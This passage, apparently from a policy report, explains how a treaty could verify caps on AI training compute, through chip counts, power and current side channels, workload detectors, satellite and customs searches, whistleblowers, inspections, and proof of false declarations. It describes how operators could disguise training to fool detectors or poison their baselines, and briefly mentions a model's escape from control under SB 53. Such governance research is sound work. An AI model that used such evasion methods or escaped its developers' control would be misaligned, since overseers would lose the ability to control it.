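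The number of chips should be the most accurate entry. Inspectors can count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras to ensure none leave. They have to be thorough, since missing 1 percent of a million chips would be enough to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's power supply and inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators. The verifier should also test the chips' peak speed against reference chips, because a manufacturer from the inspected country might understate it.

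The achievable speed is much less certain. A verifier could count active chip-hours and assume that declared work ran efficiently. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours, and at 50 percent it takes 56 million. An operator that achieves 50 percent but convinces the verifier that it achieved only 40 can hide 14 million chip-hours, enough for another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest operator achieves only 40, the extra 14 million hours look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, although this would mean sharing technology with a rival.

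### Estimating computation from power use

A verifier could also try to calculate the number of operations directly from electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the data also mattered because, for example, multiplying by zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying by varied numbers.

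An operator can exploit this by declaring work on data that takes more energy to process, running it on data that takes less, and using the energy saved for secret work. The researchers built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with only the declared work and one that included secret work. The secret work equaled as much as 41 percent of the chip's peak capacity.

They also calculated an upper limit on the hidden work that a power reading cannot exclude, and how far additional knowledge would lower it.

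| What the verifier knows, cumulatively | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of peak capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy used and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at the same clock speed | 34% |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested pieces of an AI model | 7% |
| That the chip was in use throughout, so its background power was never at its lowest | 6% |

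The first figure exceeds 100 percent because the hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. Re-execution helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and Kimpson and colleagues found no ready-to-use method of establishing it. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 100 percent. The limits may overstate the danger because they assume the operator can get every advantage at once. But even 6 percent of the peak capacity of a million H100s is almost 2 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for 18 runs at a cap of 10^26. The measurements come from single A100s, and nobody has yet extended them to a whole data center.

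### Confirming that chips are idle

Power meters are more useful for confirming idle time. In the same experiments, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, far below its maximum of 400. A verifier could also send chips timed puzzles, which a chip secretly doing other work should answer late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including large matrix multiplications and tests of whether data is in the chip's memory. The paper describes the results as indicators of use, not as proof that a chip was idle.

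The simplest solution is to switch idle chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten would switch off any hardware that the verifier cannot otherwise check, and would continuously confirm that it stays off. The verifier can then exclude the chips' time from the account without estimating speed, but the owner loses the use of expensive equipment.

### Limiting the connections between racks

The verifier could also make some chips unsuitable for large training runs, which need far more communication between chips than running a chatbot does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

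The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses Google's traffic in late 2025 to estimate that a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents needs to receive only about 20 kilobytes of text per second. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would allow this. But sending a 10-gigabyte set of corrections to a model's parameters at that rate would take 28 hours, and according to the essay, training a leading model would probably require thousands of these exchanges.

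Time on these chips would not need an exact explanation, because conventional large-scale training across the racks would be impractical. However, developers are learning to train with less communication. The essay estimates that training copies separately and merging them occasionally reduces communication by a factor of at least 1,000, and that compressing the corrections reduces it by a factor of at least 100. A connection limit that works today could therefore fail while the treaty is still in force.

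### Telling training from customer service

If the treaty restricts only training, the verifier can exclude work from the remainder once it has established that the work is not training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) noted that the simplest way to classify work uses only the type and number of chips a customer has rented. Researchers have since tested physical signals for this purpose.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, ordinary model use and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The moment when the chip updated a model's parameters was especially easy to recognize. Disguises made the task harder, and detection of one type of disguised training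 fell to between 48 and 88 percent. An additional test that looked for each parameter update restored detection to at least 98 percent.

A classifier trained to recognize only some disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it flags everything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary model use, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the permitted work is being recorded, the detector learns to treat training as permitted. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work was enough to hide one form of disguised training completely.

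The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The sample is small, but at that rate a million chips would produce about 2.7 million false alarms a day. The verifier would have to look for alarms that persist on thousands of chips at once, as they would in a large training run.

A single meter for the whole building would produce far fewer alarms. Large training runs alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

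The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but at least 87 percent of runs were still caught over a full day. In small experiments, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. If this also holds for large models, the disguise would use up much of the remainder the operator was trying to exploit. But the results come from a model of a data center's power use, and the researchers did not test batteries large enough to smooth out that power use completely.

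Network taps like the one described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* provide separate evidence. Chips that supposedly serve customers should be receiving customers' questions and sending back answers. If the chips are busy without that traffic, the operator has to explain what they are doing.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary model use, because most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which require the same calculations as answering a customer. These attempts also need little communication between racks, so connection limits do much less to prevent them.

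*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that existing prototypes for checking ordinary model use would barely slow this kind of training. It argues that a verifier would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computing, erase the servers' memory every few minutes, or leave less than 0.01 percent of their output unexplained. Nobody had demonstrated any of these when the essay was written, though its author later judged some of them feasible at short notice. The 95 percent target is also meant to slow AI development as a whole, but it would not enforce a small cap, because the remaining 5 percent of a million chips could do 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

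The laws compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) set thresholds for training computation but none for running finished models. A treaty could count the model's attempts as training whenever the results are used to update a model. The verifier would then have to trace where each output goes, since the same answer might go to a customer, an employee or a store of training data. Companies probably have the necessary records. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), they are likely to track their computing closely to control costs.

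### Customers' private work

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents but often not what the customer does with them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they estimate each customer's total computation from the number of chips used and the time spent using them, check the estimate against billed hours, and report it to the US government twice a year. The cloud companies would also have to share information, because a customer could split its computing among them. A customer that rented 15,000 H100s for 60 days from each of four companies could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP with each and 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

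Such totals set an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. To show that a large customer used its computing for something else, the verifier needs data that may include medical records or trade secrets. Some AI companies also promise not to keep customers' data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping it for only a few days, letting customers store it themselves, or storing only a random sample chosen by the verifier. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model, so confidentiality is the main obstacle.

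They also consider exempting small customers, who would only confirm their own use. However, these customers might not notice if the operator answered their questions with a somewhat smaller model than it declared. This would free chips that the operator could use for something else.

### Scientific and military work

AI chips can also simulate the climate or the movement of molecules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a verifier cannot distinguish this work from AI training by power use alone, and a simulation with a regular rhythm could set off the detector for whole buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to other types of chip where possible. Otherwise, the verifier could examine the code or repeat parts of the calculation. Much scientific work isn't secret, so the operator could often show it to the verifier.

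Governments will be far less willing to do that with military or intelligence work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that future treaties may have to cover even this work. They conclude that rules on data center computing could not be verified today, but probably could be after about five years of serious effort. Like Cankaya's design, their plan needs special monitoring equipment and a secure place to check secret work.

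Until then, states will probably demand exemptions, and all the computing at an exempt site belongs in the unexplained remainder. In a year, a military data center with 100,000 H100s could complete more than twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP each. To keep a country's exempt sites from completing one within a year, the treaty would have to limit them to about 7,900 H100-equivalents in total. Even then, the sites could complete a run by continuing it into a second year, unless the treaty also required them to erase unfinished models and let the verifier confirm the erasure.

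## Looking for undeclared data centers and dispersed chips

Meters, network taps and re-execution only work at sites the verifier knows about. If a government honestly declares a million chips but keeps another 100,000 in a tunnel, the declared chips will pass every check. To find the others, the verifier has to search for traces of them, such as their power use, sales records and the people who installed them.

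### How small a hidden site can be

The difficulty of the search depends on how small a site can be and still break the treaty. The running times in this table again assume that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | An industrial site with its own large power supply and cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
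| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 290 days |

Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes 7,900 H100-equivalents. A site with that many chips would be close to the size that satellites can reliably find. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 79 H100-equivalents to finish in the same time, so under a lower cap the verifier has to look for sites that resemble ordinary buildings.

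### Satellite and thermal images

According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s and the rest of their servers draw about 130 megawatts, which is roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to disguise.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why cooling reveals large sites but not small ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks unusual for a building that size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a supermarket.

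Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, assuming nobody is hiding them. Their evidence is a single study in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. If a government or company is hiding a site, they cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Rahman (2026) is more confident, writing in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale data centers cannot be hidden. Both could be right, since the leading companies' sites are now much larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents. But a government could exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP with a far smaller site.

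Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. In January 2026 the company SatVu released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The site mines bitcoin, but the heat does not show what its computers are calculating.

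Researchers already track the largest sites without special access. Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar effort. Researchers have time to spot these sites while they are being built. The sites that Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

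Epoch AI's analysts usually start with a lead. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and recognized the company's style of building. A secret government project would not provide leads such as press releases or public permit applications. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites Epoch AI had identified also held only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. Open tracking is therefore good evidence about the largest sites but does not locate most of the world's chips.

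### Electricity records

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. An electricity company's records could therefore reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, if the company shares them or a foreign intelligence agency obtains them.

Round-the-clock power use narrows the search but doesn't identify the site. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide used more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines can also draw power around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A hidden site using 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

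A government could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Generating enough power would be much harder for a giant project. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, Epoch AI calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, even with more efficient future chips. New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average. Electricity records can therefore rule out an enormous secret project with more confidence than one with 10,000 chips.

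### Production, sales and customs records

Chips leave records before anyone switches them on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If this worked, the verifier would have to search only for chips that existed before the treaty. China makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would also need access to its factories.

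Customs records can show where chips went after they were sold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of AI chip imports built from customs and production data. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for regions that import far more hardware than their declared data centers need. Their model is Blue Lantern, a program under which the US State Department checks buyers of American weapons before licensing a sale, before shipment and after delivery. Baker and colleagues would also examine the records of companies that supply data centers with other specialized equipment, such as cooling systems, which a buyer of smuggled chips may still order openly.

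Records of chips already in use have large gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million belong to Chinese, smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Chips with a known owner may still be at an unknown location.

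### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could then pick entries at random and ask to see the chips. They could also compare the registry with the manufacturers' sales records to look for unregistered chips.

Bloomberg reported that the cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, because the chips might be in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. But a verifier who made such a comparison would know which company to question and how many chips it had to account for.

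Visiting every chip is expensive, so some proposals would check chips' locations remotely. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. This could show that a chip registered in Singapore is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in.

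A location check can confirm that an honest owner's chip is roughly where it should be. A hidden chip would not respond, but neither would a broken one. A treaty could treat a missing response as a reason to inspect, or require owners to present any chip that stops responding. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, which is doubtful if a government has the chip in its own laboratory.

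### How many chips are missing

The best-studied gap in the records is the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity. If these chips worked together at the usual efficiency, they could complete about 83 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

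Epoch AI's researchers approached the number from two directions:

- **Diversion.** They added up public allegations about chips that had left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it for smuggling that nobody had discovered. The result was about 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the market. The result was about 700,000.

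The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. The largest guess in the diversion estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers used a central value of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may differ from those for chip smuggling. In the resale estimate, a typical seller might handle anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Averaging the two estimates also narrows the combined range, so some of its apparent precision comes from the method.

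Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

China's total stock is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip the country has obtained, by whatever means. A companion article estimates the total from the computing that Chinese companies and agencies seem to use. ChinaTalk notes that in this second estimate, changing the assumed share of chips in use at any moment by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 chips. That many H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 days.

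China could declare its smuggled chips under a future treaty, and might want to if the treaty promised not to punish past purchases. But it could also leave out several hundred thousand chips and still declare a total that foreign governments found plausible.

### Money and insiders

A large data center is expensive enough for banks to notice. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, and TechSpot cites an Epoch AI estimate of $18 billion for the construction of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. These reports could expose a company that spreads its purchases among front companies, but they would do little to expose a government that pays from a secret budget through its own banks.

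People may be the best source of information about sites that leave few physical traces. Engineers, electricians, drivers and accountants all learn something about a data center, and any of them could report it. Wasil and colleagues take the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money.

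Whistleblowing is much riskier for an engineer at a secret government site than for a banker in New York. The site's managers may also monitor employees' messages and forbid them to travel. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, so that a potential whistleblower doesn't have to contact them first. Inspectors would have to choose the interviewees themselves and speak to each one without a government official in the room. They could, for example, ask former employees of declared data centers where their colleagues had gone.

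Historical evidence on how long insiders keep quiet is mixed. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's cover for biological weapons work, employed tens of thousands of people. Its first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the organization was created.

### Challenge inspections

Satellite images, power records and tips can point to a suspicious building, but someone usually has to go inside to confirm whether it holds AI chips. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects, whether or not the host has declared it. Racks of AI chips are easy to recognize from inside. Baker and colleagues expect images and public reports to be most useful when combined with challenge inspections. They also recommend searching declared data centers for hidden rooms.

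Short-notice inspections work better against large sites. If each server holds eight chips, a data center with 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 servers, and its owner could hardly remove them in a day while foreign officials watched the gates. A site with 100 chips has 13 servers, which fit into one truck.

Governments may also be unwilling to request inspections. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although every party has the right to request one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They write that states have historically not invoked such inspections when the violator had a great power as a patron. An AI treaty would have this problem from the start, because the most likely suspects are themselves great powers.

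They propose that certain anomalies, such as unexplained power use, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. But the parties would have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and a sensitive one would send inspectors to many innocent sites. At 20 inspections a year, visiting each of the 137 known American cryptocurrency mines once would take almost seven years.

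### Registering small clusters

All of these methods work best on large sites, and a violator could use many small ones. Rahman estimates that exceeding a compute cap with hardware kept below proposed registration thresholds would cost about $1.6 million for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments. If they are roughly right, a small company could afford to exceed the lowest cap, but only governments and very rich companies could afford to exceed the highest, and spending on that scale should leave financial and customs records.

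The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, has drafted rules strict enough to address small clusters. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned outright. The search for hidden chips rests on several duties:

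- **Registration.** Within 120 days, each state must move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. It must give a new international agency the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update this register at least every 90 days.
- **Transfers.** States must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and let the agency watch. Broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction.
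- **Foreign surveillance.** States may not interfere with each other's satellites and other lawful means of monitoring, or deliberately conceal anything from them.
- **Whistleblowers.** States must protect people who report violations and offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Confidentiality agreements cannot prevent such reports.
- **Challenge inspections.** A majority of the agency's 15-member council can order one on credible information. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country can receive at most 20 a year unless the council changes the limit.

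The ban on concealment would be new for a treaty with many parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven such bans and ten promises not to interfere with surveillance, all in treaties between two states. Under the inspection rules, the inspected state must approve the inspectors, so it could delay a visit by rejecting names unless the parties had already agreed on a list.

MIRI later found that counting only computing capacity left a gap. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second threshold, which also requires a cluster to be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. Running more sites takes more purchases and more technicians,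 which makes it more likely that someone will reveal the operation.

#### How intrusive the rules would be

The registration threshold of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would spare almost all private individuals. The rules could also exempt phones and home computers for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5 to 10 percent of them worldwide, which nobody could organize in secret.

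The rules would burden universities, hospitals and small companies much more. A laboratory with a few servers would have to move them into a monitored facility and could not relocate them without two weeks' notice. The memory threshold extends these requirements to some smaller clusters. Ten Nvidia H200s are enough to reach it because each has 141 gigabytes of memory, although the H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100. The draft also lets the agency monitor the employment and whereabouts of some AI researchers, which intrudes on individuals more than any register of machines.

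Most of this burden follows from the low cap. To find every site that could complete 10^24 FLOP in a year, a verifier has to know about clusters of fewer than 100 H100-equivalents. MIRI thinks the burden is justified because it believes superhuman AI could kill everyone. A government that considers this unlikely would have little reason to accept such close monitoring, and might prefer a higher cap and a register of only large data centers. MIRI describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

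### Estimating the chance of discovery

MIRI concludes that consolidating chips, protecting whistleblowers and carrying out inspections would together make it "highly unlikely" that a dispersed training operation could stay secret, but it does not give a probability. It argues that an operation with tens of thousands of sites could never guarantee everyone's silence. This is true, but a violator may be willing to go ahead without that guarantee.

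The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends heavily on how likely each person is to talk. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to expose it, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 63 percent. If each person's chance is 0.01 percent, the total falls to 10 percent. Nobody has good data on which individual chance is more realistic for a secret AI project, and people who work under the same threats do not decide independently.

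The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Readers' comments under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quote the project's estimate, with 80 percent confidence, that China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing before the agreement began. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

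This estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both China's diversion and the United States' countermeasures are competent. It covers only what China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might still have strong suspicions. The median also does not account for the chance of discovery. The estimate applies to a future with many more chips, because 1.5 million would be at most 1.4 percent of the total only if the world had at least 107 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 22 million at the end of 2025. The team writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

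Epoch AI's 25 percent figure is an assumption about how much past smuggling was discovered, under export controls that Chinese buyers had no duty to help enforce. The AI Futures Project estimates how much one country might hide under an agreement. Neither figure gives the probability that a verifier would find a particular secret data center.

### Adding up weak signals

Methods that would each probably miss a hidden data center can have a good chance of finding it when used together. If five methods each have a 30 percent chance of finding it and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. Wasil and colleagues compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

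Weak signals about the same building combine in a similar way. Suppose the odds that a given warehouse hides a data center are 1 to 1,000. The verifier then learns four things about it, each four times as likely if the warehouse does hide one. The odds rise by a factor of 4^4, or 256, which makes the probability about 20 percent. That is high enough to justify an inspection, although the warehouse probably doesn't hide a data center.

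Both calculations fail if the signals share a cause. High power use and large chillers are almost the same evidence, because any business that uses a lot of electricity, including a cryptocurrency mine, needs cooling. A government that builds underground and generates its own power can evade both satellites and electricity records. Repeating a satellite picture every month adds little if the same roof covers the site each time. A purchase record and an insider's report are more useful together because they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

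A search that finds nothing should make the verifier more confident that no secret site exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to detect one. It rules out a site completely only if it could not have missed one. Suppose the verifier first thought there was a 10 percent chance of a secret site. After a clean search by five independent methods with a combined detection probability of 83 percent, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If one hiding place could defeat all five methods, so that together they were no better than one, the chance falls only to about 7 percent.

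The result also applies only to the kind of site the search could have found. Satellite images that show nothing suspicious are good evidence against an undeclared data center of 100,000 H100-equivalents built in the open, but almost no evidence about a hundred sites of 100 each. The verifier should therefore state what size of site it looked for and its estimated chance of finding one. It would also have to repeat the search, because a government can start building after the inspectors leave.

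## Proving that a declaration was false

A search for undeclared computing will often find evidence that contradicts a declaration before it finds a forbidden training run. Suppose a company declares that 40,000 of its H100s were off throughout March and April, but the electricity supplier's meter shows that the hall holding them drew 28 megawatts the whole time, about what 40,000 H100s use at full load. The verifier doesn't know what the chips computed, so it can only suspect that the company broke a cap on training runs. But if the treaty also makes a false declaration a breach, the verifier can prove that breach by showing that the meter readings contradict the declaration.

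Arms control treaties already require states to supply information. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) distinguishes the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on using chemical weapons from its duty to supply specified information on time, but counts both as obligations. A state can therefore breach the duty to inform while keeping to the ban.

The false declaration might also be the company's only breach. At the usual efficiency, 40,000 H100s could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training in two months, which alone would not exceed a cap of 10^26 even if all the chips were used to train one model.

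### What the verifier has to show

The verifier needs a duty to declare, a precise statement, evidence that contradicts it and a discrepancy large enough to matter.

If a treaty punished false statements without requiring any statements, the safest course would be to say nothing. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the law would have this effect. One thought that penalizing false statements does more good than harm if developers must also give enough detail about catastrophic risk. A narrow duty to declare leaves a similar gap. Under SB 53, developers generally have to report losing control of a model only if this kills or injures someone, so the reporting rule usually lets them keep quiet about a harmless escape.

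A dispute from February 2026 shows why the statement must be precise. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear. If the two sides disagree about what a framework requires, they can't agree on whether a company told the truth about following it.

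Evidence that a declaration was false has to concern the same chips, dates and kind of work as the declaration, and has to differ from it by more than the measurement error. Power readings, invoices and re-execution can all meet this test. The verifier's own estimate of what the declaring party probably has is much weaker evidence.

Drafters also have to decide how large an error must be to count as non-compliance. In 1992 the IAEA confirmed that Romania had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985 without reporting it. The agency treats 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, which is 80,000 times as much. Romania's new government had disclosed the matter itself, but the agency's director general still reported non-compliance to the board, according to a United Nations document.

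An equally strict AI treaty would put almost every party in breach, since someone will always miscount a few chips. A percentage threshold would be too generous to large countries, because 1 percent of a million chips is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year. The treaty could instead disregard errors that add up to fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents nationwide. A run of that size would take about eight years on 1,000 H100s.

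### Whether intent should matter

Under the general law of state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation when it fails to do what the obligation requires, whatever its officials intended, unless the obligation itself makes intent relevant. Treaty drafters can therefore choose whether a false declaration must be deliberate to count as a breach.

Requiring intent protects honest parties but makes the verifier's task much harder. A meter can show that chips were running, but the verifier needs emails, a witness or a telling pattern of errors to show that an official knew this when signing the declaration. If honest mistakes are as likely to overstate the number of chips as to understate it, ten independent errors would all understate it about once in 1,000 times. But the errors may not be independent, since one wrong formula in a spreadsheet could produce all ten.

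A treaty would do better to make any material falsehood a breach and to consider intent when deciding on the response. A party that made an honest mistake would have to correct it and perhaps accept another inspection. Evidence of deliberate deception would justify a stronger response, but the verifier would not need it to establish a breach.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material on May 4, 1992. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to a history published by the United Nations, and said it had separated all of this in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it.

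The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea's plutonium and waste matched neither each other nor what the country had said about the fuel. In a briefing to the Security Council, which the IAEA (1993) published, Hans Blix compared them to two odd gloves. The matching waste and plutonium had to exist somewhere else. But inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, as in a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

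The inspectors then looked for the missing waste, which is harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated about 200 cubic meters of waste for each kilogram. The agency asked for access to two sites. One was a building that its officials had visited in September 1992, when their hosts said it had only one floor. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, pictures from that autumn showed an apparent waste store being covered with earth and planted with trees.

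North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency was using another country's intelligence. On April 1, 1993, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance. The board based this finding on the country's refusal to give access and information, although the agency had strong physical evidence that the declaration was wrong. The board also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no material to weapons. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) recorded that the agency had never been able to verify the declaration. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, did not show how much plutonium the country had hidden in 1992, because it had separated more in the meantime.

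### Iraq and the word "and"

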